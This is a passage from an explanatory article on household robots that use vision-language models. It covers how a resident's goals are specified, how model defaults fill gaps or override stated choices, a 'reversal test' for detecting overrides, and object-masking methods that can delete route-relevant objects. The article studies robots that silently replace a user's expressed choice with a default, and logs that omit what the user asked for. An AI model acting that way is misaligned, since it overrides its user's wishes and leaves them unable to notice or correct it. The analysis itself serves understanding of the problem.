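# Vision-language models' assumptions about which objects matter, and what the individual user wants

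## Household robots, vision-language models and how a goal is given

A household robot that tidies, fetches and puts things away has to work out which objects in a room matter for the task and where each of them should go. Many robots now rely for both judgements on a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text from the internet. The model has learned a lot about what is usual in homes, such as that mugs are usually kept in kitchens and that puzzle pieces on a carpet usually mean nobody has cleared up yet. But a particular resident may want something unusual. The model's *default* is what it assumes without any information about this resident. When the default differs from the resident's own choice, the robot may act on the default, and the resident may not notice.

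Robots of this kind are only just reaching homes. On 17 September 2026, the Californian company Figure published results from 30 homes that its humanoid had never entered. The robot finished the whole task in 56% of trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* lists the tasks as folding towels, making beds and tidying living rooms by gathering scattered objects such as toys into a basket. A rival, 1X, takes pre-orders for its NEO robot at $20,000 and offers remote human supervision for chores that the robot cannot yet manage. Experts in CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) expect wider adoption to take years.

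### The models inside the robot

A large language model (LLM) learns from text alone and produces text. In a robot, it never receives the camera image, so another component has to describe the scene in text, often as just a list of object names. The LLM has no access to anything the description omits.

*Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) defines a vision-language model (VLM) as a model pretrained on web images and text that answers questions about images. The question can be "what is on the table?" or "which of these things is out of place?", and the second requires more than recognizing the objects in the image.

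A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a VLM adapted to output robot movements from camera images and an instruction. The first was Google's RT-2, in 2023. It expressed arm movements as text tokens, the word-pieces that such models read and write, so a network that could describe a picture could also produce a motion. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) uses a narrower definition, which excludes any system whose VLM only chooses from a set of pre-built skills.

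A tidying robot has to recognise objects, choose what to do with them and move its arm, and designers divide these jobs among the models in different ways. *RoboTidy* (2025), a benchmark for household tidying, handles each job separately. A VLM identifies the objects and containers in the workspace. An LLM then derives sorting rules from what each container already holds and writes a list of actions in the form "action (object, container)". A gripper carries out the listed actions.

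Google's robots combine the first two jobs. Google DeepMind (2026) describes Gemini Robotics ER 2, released on 30 July, as a VLM that acts as the robot's agent and plans tasks lasting several minutes. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* explains that the model hands the motor work to a separate VLA. Huh, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *HomeBody*, ask whether the VLA is needed. In their system the VLM calls skills such as walking to a place, picking something up or opening a drawer. With GPT Astra as the VLM, a humanoid cleared up a kitchen it had not seen before. By the tighter definition, that robot has no VLA. Google's Gemini 4 models instead control robot arms by writing and running code.

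At the other extreme, one network does everything. Kadam and Parsa put π0.5, a 2025 VLA, here, although it generates a short text subtask before it outputs movements. It cleaned homes that were not in its training data.

Separating the choice of action from the movement affects what a resident could check. RoboTidy writes the choice as a line of text before anything moves, so someone could in principle read "mug, sink" and object. With a network that goes straight from pixels to motion, the resident may not see the choice until the arm reaches for the mug.

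### Bringing a room to a wanted state

Researchers usually study tidying as a case of *rearrangement*, in which a robot or simulated agent must bring a physical environment into a specified goal state. Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020) proposed this as a standard task in *Rearrangement*. Examples include setting a table, loading a dishwasher and cleaning a bedroom.

Their formal version is short. The room starts in a state s₀. There is a set S* of acceptable final states, since a book may lie anywhere on the table and still be on the table. The robot does not receive S*. It receives a goal specification

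g = φ(s₀, S*),

where φ is whatever procedure turns the wanted outcome into something the robot can take in, such as a sentence or a photograph. The robot succeeds if it brings the room from s₀ to any state in S*, working only from g and its own sensors. In an experiment the designer knows S* and can score the result. In a home only the resident knows it, and perhaps not in full until the robot does something wrong.

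In an invented household, a resident asks a robot to "tidy the living room". The resident's mug belongs on the desk, an unfinished jigsaw must stay where it is on the floor, and the robot must not carry anything wet past the orchid. The orchid matters to how the robot should do the job, even though the request never names it and the robot has no reason to touch it.

Two of these wishes are easy to express as goal states, since every state in S* has the mug on the desk and the jigsaw on the floor. The wish about the orchid is harder because it concerns the robot's route, and Batra and colleagues explicitly take no stand on the states a robot passes through. The room can end up the same whether the robot carried a dripping cloth past the orchid or went the long way round.

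Batra and colleagues' scoring scheme includes a "do no harm" test that might catch such cases. They add it so that a robot scores nothing if it puts the right objects in the right places but wrecks the rest of the scene. In its simplest form, the test checks that no object outside the task has moved. A robot could therefore damage the orchid with its cloth and still pass, as long as the orchid stayed in place. The jigsaw is protected only if it counts as outside the task, and the robot still has to find out whether "tidy the living room" includes a jigsaw on the floor. They also allow for more elaborate tests tuned to each object, but a designer would have to know about the orchid beforehand.

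### What each way of giving the goal leaves open

*A sentence* is the easiest way to give a goal. Batra and colleagues note that language is typically underspecified and that several final states may satisfy the same words. *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking a robot to put the utensils, the napkin and the plate on the table. The request does not specify where the fork goes relative to the plate, or whether the distance matters. The user could add that the fork belongs 2 cm to the right of the plate and 5 cm from the table's edge, but few people would want to give a robot such detailed instructions.

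Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Bridging Language and Action* that language can express prohibitions, such as "watch out for the vase", which a robot could hardly infer from a picture of the finished room. The resident could likewise state the orchid rule in a short sentence, but only if they thought of it.

*A goal image* shows the room as it should be, and it specifies the positions of visible objects almost completely. Batra and colleagues point out that if an object is out of view in the picture, any hidden place is consistent with it, and that a picture is a poor way to ask for one thing inside another. Sundaresan and colleagues object that a goal image specifies too much. A photograph of the invented living room on a good day shows the mug on the desk and the jigsaw on the floor, but also a half-drawn curtain and last week's newspaper on the sofa. Nothing in the photograph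 separates what the resident cares about from what happened to be there.

Batra and colleagues come close to the same point when they discuss another option, letting the robot explore the room in its goal state and later telling it to "make it like it was before". They suggest also exposing the robot to rooms in the wrong state, so that it can tell important attributes from unimportant ones. This implies that the robot can't learn what matters from the right state alone.

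Sundaresan and colleagues' remedy is a hand-drawn sketch, in which the person draws the objects that matter and may leave out the rest. They trained a robot policy on about 80,000 recorded trajectories, with machine-made sketches as goals. In scenes with distracting objects, human raters scored this policy 1.63 times as high for spatial alignment and 1.5 times as high for semantic alignment as a policy given goal images. This is decent evidence that leaving things out helps. But an omission is ambiguous. A resident who draws the desk, the mug and the jigsaw but not the orchid may not care about the orchid, or may not have thought of it while drawing.

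*A mask* marks an object directly. Shahriar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, add an extra yes-or-no layer to the camera image, in which only the pixels of the target are switched on. An object detector can redraw the layer at every time step, so the mark follows the target as the camera moves. With this signal robot arms reached their targets 99% of the time, including objects that were absent from training. A mask over the mug leaves no doubt about which object the robot should go to, and contains no information about the desk. (Other systems have a model produce a relevance mask, a yes-or-no mark on everything in the scene, which hands over the choice of what to mark as well.)

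*Example placements* let the robot infer the goal from what the resident has done before. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (Collin and Ayub, 2026) uses both earlier arrangements by the same person in the same room and the current positions of objects there. TidyBot, an earlier robot, likewise generalised from a few of a user's placements. If the mug has been on the desk in every earlier arrangement, the robot has good evidence about where it belongs, but much less about where to put a vase that arrived yesterday. Collin and Ayub stress that the current state of the room is also unreliable evidence, because some objects may already be in the wrong place. Like S* itself, examples of where things ended up do not record the path around the orchid.

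Batra and colleagues list two more exact formats for a goal, coordinates for each object and logical statements such as "plate 1 is on table 1", though they concede that the logical form is not a natural interface for people. Even coordinates may not cover everything in the room. *RobotAgentBench* (2026), a set of test tasks for robots, uses a friendlier format, a written household memory. It records where belongings go and how to sort the waste, and objects already in their correct places should remain undisturbed. Such a memory could hold all three of the invented resident's wishes if somebody had written them down.

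### Why designers let a pretrained model fill the rest

Usually nobody will have told a household robot where every object goes. Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022), in *Housekeep*, a benchmark in which a simulated robot tidies a house without instructions about particular objects, call defining the goal by hand "tedious", since it takes a rule for where every object can or cannot go. They asked people to sort the possible places for 268 kinds of object in 17 types of room, and ten object-and-room pairs took a participant 21 minutes on average. At that rate, one person would need about 160 hours to go through every pair once. A real resident would need less time, because no single home contains all these objects and rooms, but people also bring new things home, and those have to be sorted too.

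Kant and colleagues conclude that a robot should not require an explicit goal for a chore like tidying, and should infer from common sense what people would prefer. A pretrained model makes this easier. Yao and colleagues describe text from the web as a rich source of common-sense knowledge, and reusing it spares designers much of the engineering for each new task. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) credits the same internet-scale knowledge with letting robots handle a huge variety of household items without training on each one. RoboTidy relies on this knowledge when the resident's habits don't cover a new item. If the item fits none of the rules that the LLM has inferred from the existing containers, the LLM chooses both the container and the action.

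The effect of web data on VLAs is less clear than this suggests. Kadam and Parsa report that when π0.5's developers removed parts of its training data, they found that web data helped mainly with objects missing from the robot data and had no statistically significant effect on overall task success. Data from other robots and environments mattered more in unfamiliar homes. A VLA may therefore learn where things go as much from the people who demonstrated the chores as from the internet, and in either case it learns this from someone other than the resident.

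*Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a simple case of a model filling in what an instruction leaves out. Storing an item requires a place to put it, but speakers usually don't name one. The researchers gave ChatGPT a list of objects with their categories and asked where certain items should be stored. It sorted the items into types, proposed a location for each from general knowledge, and offered further location preferences "based on common kitchen layouts".

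A common layout is a sensible guess about a stranger's kitchen but a weaker guide to what one person wants because, as Collin and Ayub observe, household rules are unwritten and what looks like clutter to one person can look normal to another. They describe someone who keeps belongings in plain sight to avoid forgetting them. A robot that followed common sense and put those belongings in drawers would make that person's life harder.

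In the invented living room, a model that relies on what is usual would probably take the mug to the kitchen and put the jigsaw back in its box. Nothing in particular would lead it to keep a wet cloth away from the orchid. The resident's four-word instruction doesn't rule out any of this.

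## When a default fills a gap and when it replaces a choice

Suppose the robot in the invented living room carries the mug to a kitchen cupboard. If the resident only asked it to tidy up, the robot made a reasonable guess that turned out wrong. But if the resident had told it that morning that the mug belongs on the desk, it replaced their choice with its own assumption. The outcome is the same, but the cases differ in what the resident had expressed and whether it reached the model.

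### How a wish reaches the robot

*User intent* is the part of a resident's preference that reaches the robot. The resident may give an instruction or place an object as an example. The robot may also have a record of what the resident has done, or only the current state of the room. Often the robot gets no information about the preference.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat all these channels as one kind of evidence. Whatever a person does is a choice from a set of options, and people tend to choose options that serve their wishes. If r scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, the probability of choosing option c is

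P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where the sum runs over every option c′ the person had, and ψ translates an option, such as a sentence, into the robot behaviour it stands for. The number β measures how reliably people choose what serves them. At β = 0 they choose at random and the robot learns nothing. At a very high β, a single choice rules out every wish that another option would have served better.

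A robot often can't see which options a person had, and Jeon and colleagues warn that it may get them wrong. A mug left on the desk is evidence that the resident wants it there only if they could easily have taken it back to the kitchen. Someone with a bad knee may have left it there just to avoid the trip.

They also separate what people communicate on purpose from what they "leak". Shoes lined up at the entrance are leaked information, because somebody arranged them deliberately but not as a message to a robot. A workable definition of an *expressed* choice is therefore one that the resident communicates on purpose, such as an instruction or a placement shown to the robot as an example. A history of behaviour or the state of the room counts only if the resident points the robot to it ("keep it like this"). This line is a convention, and it leaves out some of the ways a robot can serve the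 resident badly. A robot that ignores thirty mornings of the mug on the desk, for example, has made a poor inference but has not overridden an expressed choice.

### Filling a gap, overriding a choice, misunderstanding a request

Contract law has long used defaults to fill in what people leave unsaid. These rules apply only if the parties have not arranged something else, though some are "sticky" and hard to contract around (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) apply this idea to machines. In their example, someone is hired to move boxes across a room under a contract that doesn't mention vases. When a vase appears in the way, the worker walks round it, because law and custom add an implied term about breakages. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no such term. They argue that nobody can write a complete contract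 or fully specify a robot's goal.

*Gap-filling* is the robot's use of a default where the resident has expressed nothing. It is unavoidable and often works. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues give the example of "prepare an apple", a request that doesn't settle whether to wash or cut the apple, or where to put it. They tested whether models could name a simulated user's unstated preference. With no examples of the user's behaviour, GPT-5.5 got 82% of the preferences about storing and handling things right, but only 19% of those about the order of tasks. Three demonstrations raised these figures to 92% and 78%. The researchers wrote the preferences themselves, so real homes may well contain more preferences that no default would match.

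A robot can also fill a gap from what this particular person is doing. Linguists call this *pragmatic* inference: working out what a speaker means from context as well as words. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents an assistant that isn't told the person's goal. It models the person as having a plan for both of them and stating only part of it. It scores each possible goal by how well it explains the person's actions and words, then takes the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain plausible. In one problem, someone puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the assistant has to infer that this means three of each.

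In those household problems, the assistant gave the true goal an average probability of 0.63 when it used both words and actions, against 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. It started with equal probabilities for all goals, so it had no default about what people usually want. That was feasible with a short list of goals, but the researchers acknowledge that their method of checking every goal does not work for a long one. A model trained on the internet can handle a long list, but it also has defaults about what people usually want.

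*Override* means acting on a default even though the resident has expressed a different choice and the model has received it. In contract law terms, the robot treats a default rule as mandatory. A robot's default can also be sticky, as a contract default can, if the robot leaves the mug on the desk after a full, explicit sentence but not after "that's fine there".

In a *misunderstanding*, the resident's words affect what the robot does, but the robot misinterprets them. It may take "desk" to mean the kitchen worktop, or move the wrong mug. Xu and colleagues checked for this and found that every LLM they tested met the literal request over 95% of the time, so misread requests explain little of the gap between the plans and what the users preferred.

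### The mug in numbers

An invented calculation shows where gap-filling stops being reasonable. Before any evidence about this resident, the model gives a probability of 0.95 that a mug belongs in the cupboard and 0.05 that it belongs on the desk. (Other places are left out.) One afternoon the robot's camera shows the mug on the desk. If it lives there, the chance of seeing it there is 0.8. If it lives in the cupboard, the chance is still 0.2, because people drink from mugs at desks. By Bayes' rule,

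P(desk | seen there once) = (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.23 ≈ 0.17.

The cupboard is still nearly five times as likely as the desk, so a robot that puts the mug away there is making a fair guess. A second separate sighting would raise the desk's probability to 0.46, and a third would raise it to 0.77. If nobody touches the mug between Monday and Wednesday, seeing it on both days counts as one sighting.

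Now suppose instead that the resident says "it lives on the desk". People whose mug does live there say so with probability 0.98, and people whose mug lives in the cupboard say it with probability 0.001. From the same starting point,

P(desk | statement) = (0.05 × 0.98) / (0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.98.

Choosing the cupboard is now an override.

What the robot should do depends on how bad each mistake would be, as well as how likely it is. Under the expected-cost rule that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use, a robot that has seen the mug on the desk once should still leave it there if wrongly removing it is more than 4.75 times as bad as wrongly leaving it there.

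A strong enough prior can outweigh even a plain statement. If the model started at 0.999 for the cupboard, the statement would raise the desk only to about 0.495, leaving the cupboard slightly more probable. Putting the mug in the cupboard would still be an override, because the definition depends on what the resident expressed, not on the robot's calculation. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove the limiting case in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. A robot that acts on its estimate of a person's preferences will never carry out an order if no preference its model allows would make the ordered action the best one.

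### The reversal test

Outsiders usually can't inspect a model's prior, but they can see what the robot does. In the *reversal test*, the tester keeps the scene fixed, reverses the user's stated choice and checks whether the output changes. For example, the tester tells the robot that the mug belongs on the desk, restores the room, then tells it that the mug belongs in the cupboard. If the robot puts the mug in the cupboard both times, the statement made no difference, and in the first run the robot overrode the user's choice. A third run with no statement shows the default.

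Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, ran something close to this on VLAs in simulated scenes. They describe the robot's behaviour with the same arithmetic as the mug example,

P(action | image, instruction) ∝ P(action | image) × P(instruction | action, image),

where the first factor on the right is what the robot would do from the picture alone. They kept each scene as it was in training and asked for something else that was possible there. The VLA π0.5 touched the object in the new instruction in 30.8% of runs and the object from the old task in 65.6%. When they gave no instruction, its grasps still clustered around the old object.

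When the familiar object was removed, the rate of touching the right object rose from 39.0% to 64.4% across three models, with the same instructions. So the models could often follow the instructions, but the familiar object had been drawing them away from the right one. This default came from the robots' training demonstrations, not the internet, but the same test works for defaults from either source.

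Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Labeled Preference Transfer for Steerable Robot Manipulation*, reversed choices about how to do a task. They asked a robot to grasp an object low or high, or to place it in the centre or the corner of a container. A policy trained on labelled examples followed 88% of the grasping commands and 80% of the placing commands on a new task. After further training on that task, with demonstrations that didn't label the preference, the figures fell to 50% and 52%, about what a robot would score if it ignored the command. The further-trained policy still completed the grasping task 95% of the time and the placing task 69%. The 50% doesn't prove a fixed default, because a robot that always grasps low gets half the commands right, and so does one that grasps low or high at random. To distinguish the two, the tester has to look at the results for each command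 separately, over many runs.

A model can also change its output without following the instruction. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, labelled 381 runs in which they had altered the instruction or the scene. In 69% of them, π0.5 followed a familiar behaviour, which was sometimes a different trained task from the original. In those cases, the new wording changed the movement but didn't produce the requested one. A tester should therefore compare each output with the request as well as with the other output.

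The test also misses choices that are lost before they reach the model. A speech recogniser may drop "not", or a memory system may fail to retrieve last week's instruction. The output stays the same because the model's input stayed the same, so by the definition above the model didn't override the choice, but the resident still doesn't get what they asked for. Running the reversal twice, once on what the resident says and once on the text that enters the model, would show where the choice was lost.

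Some wishes are hard to reverse. If the only evidence of a wish is the mug standing on the desk, the tester can't reverse the wish without changing the scene. For a wish like the one about the orchid, the tester has to record the robot's route as well as the final state.

### Hard cases

Suppose the resident mistakenly says "put the jigsaw in the bin" when they mean the box. A robot that puts it in the box overrides the stated choice but does what the resident wants. Milli and colleagues defend such disobedience in principle, giving the example of a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual. They show that when people sometimes give bad orders, a robot with a correct model of their preferences does better by acting on those preferences than by obeying every order.

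A robot can mistake any unusual wish for a slip of the tongue. In the mug example, 0.001 is the chance that someone says "desk" when the mug belongs in the cupboard. If the robot sets that chance at 0.1, the statement raises the probability of the desk only to 0.34, and the robot puts the mug in the cupboard. The break-even point is about 0.05, so a modest overestimate of how often people misspeak is enough to make the robot override a sincere instruction.

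Milli and colleagues found a related danger in simulation. When the robot's model lacked something that the person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that simply followed orders. Collin and Ayub's example of someone who keeps belongings in sight so as not to forget them fits this well. If "I can see it" isn't among the things the model can value, every instruction to leave something out looks like an error. Milli and colleagues advise erring towards obedience, which seems right for mugs and jigsaws, where a mistaken order rarely does much harm. (Binning a jigsaw is worse, and a quick question would settle it.)

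Suppose one resident wants the mug on the desk and their housemate wants it in the cupboard. Whatever the robot does will go against at least one of them, which alone doesn't make it an override. If the robot chooses the cupboard because the housemate asked for it, it has settled a conflict between two expressed choices, but if it does so because mugs usually go there, it has overridden the first resident and agrees with the housemate only by coincidence. A test could distinguish these cases by reversing the housemate's request while keeping the first resident's the same.

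The resident said in March that the mug belongs on the desk, and it is now December. People do change their habits, but the default is not evidence that this one has changed, because the calculation in March already included it and the resident's statement outweighed it. New behaviour would be evidence: with the numbers above, finding the mug back in the cupboard on three separate days would lower the probability that it belongs on the desk from 0.98 to just under 0.5, provided the resident put it there.

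Suppose a resident asks a robot to keep the bleach in the fridge beside the juice, and the robot puts it under the sink instead. This is an override, though probably a justified one. The robot should still tell the resident what it is doing and why. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a supervisor who asks a robot to carry a crate above its rated capacity. The robot can comply, refuse and explain that the lift is unsafe, or refuse and offer to fetch a dolly. After either refusal, the supervisor knows that the robot won't lift the crate and can argue. A resident who only finds the bleach missing from the fridge may not know that the robot refused the request, and so has less chance to object.

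Sometimes the user has a wish they never thought to state, as when the resident cares about the orchid but didn't think to mention wet cloths. The resident has expressed no choice for the robot to override, so whatever the robot does fills a gap, well or badly. The kind of implied term Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe might protect the plant, if "don't drip on other people's flowers" is a common enough norm. They caution against building in a fixed rule, since nobody minds a broken vase when the boxes hold urgent medical equipment.

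The state of the room may show what the resident cares about. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged their homes to suit themselves. In its example, Alice sends a robot to a door and forgets to mention the vase on the way. The vase is intact although Alice has been walking about the room, so the robot infers that she avoids breaking vases and goes round it. The inference failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The intact vase was then no evidence of her wishes, and the robot walked straight into it. The same inference could fail for the orchid if the resident never carries anything wet through that part of the room, because a healthy orchid would then be no sign that they would mind it getting wet.

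### What makes a replacement quiet

A replacement is *quiet* when the result looks sensible, nobody tells the user, and nothing records that a choice was made, because each of these removes a chance to notice it.

A resident has no reason to question a sensible result. *CAST* (2025) reports that a standard VLA for robot navigation largely ignored language, yet could succeed at an instruction like "move between the rows of chairs" because avoiding collisions took it the right way. Anyone watching would have thought it was following the instruction. A mug put away in a cupboard looks like good tidying to a visitor, and perhaps to the resident too until they want a drink. Hong and colleagues' robot, which had 95% task success, would also have looked fine to anyone who counted only finished tasks.

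Showing the user what a model has assumed can take little extra work. Xu and colleagues had models write down the preference they had inferred before planning, for example that the user washes fruit before eating it. Plans improved, and anyone who read the sentence could spot a wrong inference before it led to an odd plan.

A log of a robot's actions can leave out what the user chose. RoboTidy's written plan might contain the line "mug, cupboard", which shows where the mug went but not that the resident had asked for it to go on the desk. To show that a default had replaced the resident's choice, the log would have to include the request, the default and which of the two the robot followed.

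Without such a record, the robot can also mistake the result of its own quiet override for evidence of what the resident wants. It puts the mug in the cupboard, finds it there the next day, and counts this as a sign that the resident keeps it there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues guard against this kind of error by updating the assistant's estimate of the goal only on what the person does. A household robot can do the same only if it keeps track of who moved what. Otherwise, with the numbers above, three evenings of its own tidying would cancel the resident's statement about the desk.

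## How models decide which objects matter

Before a robot chooses where to put anything, one of its components may select which objects in the room to take into account. If that component leaves out the orchid, every later component works on a scene without it. Designers include this step because clutter makes robots fail, and because a robot that attends to fewer objects can learn from fewer demonstrations. Many designers now use a pretrained model for this step, so the model's defaults determine which objects matter as well as where things go.

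### Language-guided abstraction

Peng, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Language-Guided State Abstractions*, use an LLM to build a *state abstraction*, a reduced description of a scene that keeps only what the model judges relevant to the task. They call the method language-guided abstraction (LGA). Suppose the resident of the invented living room says "put the wet cloth in the laundry basket". LGA would work like this:

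1. An image segmenter and a captioner turn the camera image into text, a list with the names and positions of the cloth, the basket, the mug, the jigsaw and the orchid.
2. The LLM receives the list and the instruction and picks out what matters for the task, here probably the cloth and the basket.
3. The system turns the shortened list back into an image of those two things alone. In the experiments this was a relevance mask over the image's pixels.

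The robot's policy, the learned rule that turns observations into movements, works from the reduced image. It never receives the instruction.

A follow-up by an overlapping team, Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, writes the whole procedure as one function,

f(s, l) = C⁻¹(LM(C(s), l)),

where s is the scene, l is the instruction, C is the captioner, LM is the language model's selection and C⁻¹ turns the selected text back into an image. No term stands for the user. Two residents who give the same instruction in the same room get the same abstraction, however differently they feel about the orchid, and anything personal has to enter through the words of l. (The follow-up adds a term for the user's preference.)

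The experiments did not test personal wishes either. Peng and colleagues used a simulated tabletop with 29 kinds of object and 81 colours and textures. For each kind and each colour, GPT-4 answered yes or no to whether the target of the instruction could look like that. Three of the researchers wrote the answers that counted as correct. For "something from a typical kitchen", these were a bowl, a pan and a container. A model therefore scores well when its answers match the researchers' idea of what is usual.

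Peng and colleagues tested LGA by training policies for 13 tasks on 10 to 50 demonstrations each and running them on 20 scenes per task. At every number of demonstrations, policies that used LGA's abstractions succeeded more often than policies trained on the raw images. Eighteen participants also listed the relevant features, once from scratch and once by editing GPT-4's answers. Writing the lists from scratch took significantly longer than editing, and policies performed about as well with the edited lists as with GPT-4's unedited ones.

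The lists participants received contain some odd choices. For a vowel with "multiple colors", GPT-4 accepted plain yellow. For a consonant with a warm colour, it accepted a dark red and green stripe but left out the red and green one. Errors like these are easy to correct when somebody sees the list.

The system can also lose an object before the LLM considers it. In tests of LGA on Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, the robot consistently fetched fruit and threw away drinks after one demonstration of each task. The failures that occurred came largely from captioning, when the segmenter had found the object but the captioner could not describe it well enough.

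### Painting objects out of the camera image

LGA trains a new policy on its reduced images. A household robot will more likely come with a VLA that is already trained, and retraining it for every cluttered worktop would be expensive. Several teams therefore edit the camera image before it reaches the VLA.

BYOVLA ("bring your own VLA") comes from Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024), in *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*. A VLM, GPT-4o, receives the first camera image, the instruction and five worked examples, and lists the objects and background areas that are not relevant to the task. A segmentation model finds each of them in the image. The system then tests whether the VLA reacts to them. This *sensitivity probe* blurs one object at a time and measures how far the planned movement changes,

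Δ(r) = average of ‖a − aᵣ‖,

where a is a movement planned from the original image and aᵣ is one planned from the image with region r blurred. If blurring an object changes the movement by 2 mm or more, an image editor paints the object out and fills the gap with plausible background. Background areas get a neutral colour instead.

The researchers tested two VLAs on a real arm in a toy kitchen. Octo put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials without clutter. Adding five distracting objects lowered its success rate by 40%, and BYOVLA restored it to the uncluttered level. Each method had 30 trials. OpenVLA put an aubergine in a pot every time without clutter and 60% of the time with it. BYOVLA recovered 20 to 25 percentage points, but this is only three or four more successes in 15 trials per method.

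Removing more objects did not always work better. When the editor painted out everything on GPT-4o's list without using the probe, Octo still performed worse than it had in uncluttered scenes. Hancock and colleagues suspect that Octo was trained on scenes with ordinary kitchen clutter, so the emptied scenes differed from its training data.

*Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that parses the instruction with fixed rules instead of relying on a VLM to judge which objects are relevant. From "put spoon on towel" it extracts a target (the spoon) and an anchor (the towel), and it protects both, along with the robot's arm, from removal. It then searches the image for items on a list of possible distractors, such as forks and spatulas, and paints them out. Because a segmenter may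 mistake a spatula for a spoon, the system compares the confidence scores for the two labels and keeps only the best candidate for the target.

With 18 distractors similar to the spoon, the VLA π0 succeeded in 43.0% of 200 simulated episodes with the original images and in 77.5% with the edited ones. On another task, putting a carrot on a plate, editing the images consistently made the results worse. Moderate clutter slightly helped the VLAs on that task when the images were unedited, perhaps because it resembled their training scenes.

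*LENS* (Liao, Holladay and colleagues, 2026) describes a third system, which also uses GPT-4o to choose which objects to keep in the image. Over 100 simulated episodes, extra bowls on the table cut the success rate of the VLA π0.5 from 85% to 50%, and painting out the irrelevant bowls raised it to 69%. On a real robot that had to put toy fruit in a bowl, success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 18 of 40.

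These gains matter to users too. A robot that picks up a spatula when someone has asked for a spoon has also failed to do what they wanted. Masking can even help a robot follow an unusually specific choice. Song and colleagues asked for the "spoon with green handle" among four objects that resembled it but differed in details such as colour. Editing the image raised success from 57% to 73%. (With one such distractor it lowered success from 74% to 69%, so the benefit was not uniform.)

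For robots that plan by calculation, pruning can determine whether a task is feasible. In another of Liao and colleagues' experiments, a robot had to push a block through clutter. With seven objects, a controller that modelled all of them took over 4,000 seconds on average. When a VLM chose which objects to model, average times stayed between about 40 and 135 seconds.

It is also fairer to compare a masked robot with a VLA that receives the full image than with an ideal robot that knows about the orchid. The VLA has the orchid's pixels but may still let a wet cloth touch the plant. None of these image-editing experiments included a person who cared about one of the distractors, so they measure how masking affects the named task but not any harm to such a person.

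### An object that matters only for the route

Hancock and colleagues stipulate that a distracting object does not affect the path the robot must take to reach its goal, which would make the object safe to remove. This is reasonable for an orange lying beside a plate but false for the orchid, because the acceptable route for a wet cloth depends on where the orchid stands. Yet they prompt GPT-4o for objects "not relevant for completing the task". A VLM could correctly list the orchid, because the cloth can reach the basket whatever happens to the orchid.

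The sensitivity probe can then make this worse. Suppose the VLA has learned from its demonstrations to steer round houseplants. Blurring the orchid changes the planned movement by several centimetres, so the probe marks the orchid as a distraction and the editor removes it. The system would have left the orchid in the image if the VLA had ignored it, so BYOVLA is most likely to delete the orchid when the VLA would have avoided it. However, the probe normally runs only at the start of a task, so an orchid further along the route would stay visible if it didn't affect the first few movements.

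The same problem arises for any solid object in the way. *RoboPRO* (2026), a set of simulated tests, places bottles, plant pots and other clutter in the space the arm would normally sweep through. These objects aren't in the instruction and the robot doesn't have to grasp them, but it fails the test if it touches them.

Some designs remove an object for only part of the process. In the version of LENS for a task planner, the robot cannot move a pruned object but still checks for collisions with it. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explicitly rejects the assumption that distractors leave the robot's path unaffected. Its robot uses a network that predicts what the camera will show after each possible movement, and unfamiliar objects can corrupt these predictions. So the system erases these objects from the image, makes the predictions,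 and puts the objects back before a VLM checks the plans for collisions. With unfamiliar distractors, this raised success up to threefold.

Either design would probably stop a robot from knocking the orchid over, but might not stop it from dripping on the leaves. In Chen and colleagues' system, the VLM that checks the plans has the orchid in view and could reject the route if it treated dripping as a problem, whereas a collision checker can reject a route only for a collision.

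Liao and colleagues let the VLM revise its choice of objects, but only after a failure such as a timeout or an error code. A robot that drips on the orchid but delivers the cloth produces neither, so the system would count the run as a success and the VLM would not revise its choice.

*StageCraft* (Pangaonkar, Rath and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond editing the image by having the robot physically clear objects from its workspace before it starts the task. A VLM identifies which sets of objects were present when the policy succeeded in earlier runs, then picks the fewest removals that recreate one of those sets. Success rose by an average of 40 percentage points across three real-world tasks. The method is deliberately cautious about unfamiliar objects, so the robot removes any distractor absent from the earlier runs, such as a new orchid on the worktop. The resident could at least see that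 the robot had moved the orchid, whereas they would have no such sign if it had only edited the orchid out of its image.

### Why a later component cannot restore what the mask deletes

The trouble with deletion follows from the structure of these systems, and a short argument shows it. Take two versions of the living room. In room A the orchid stands on the direct route to the laundry basket, and in room B it is on a far windowsill. Everything else is the same. If the LLM judges the orchid irrelevant, both rooms reduce to a cloth and a basket:

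f(s_A, l) = f(s_B, l).

A policy π that receives only the abstraction then has the same input in both rooms, so

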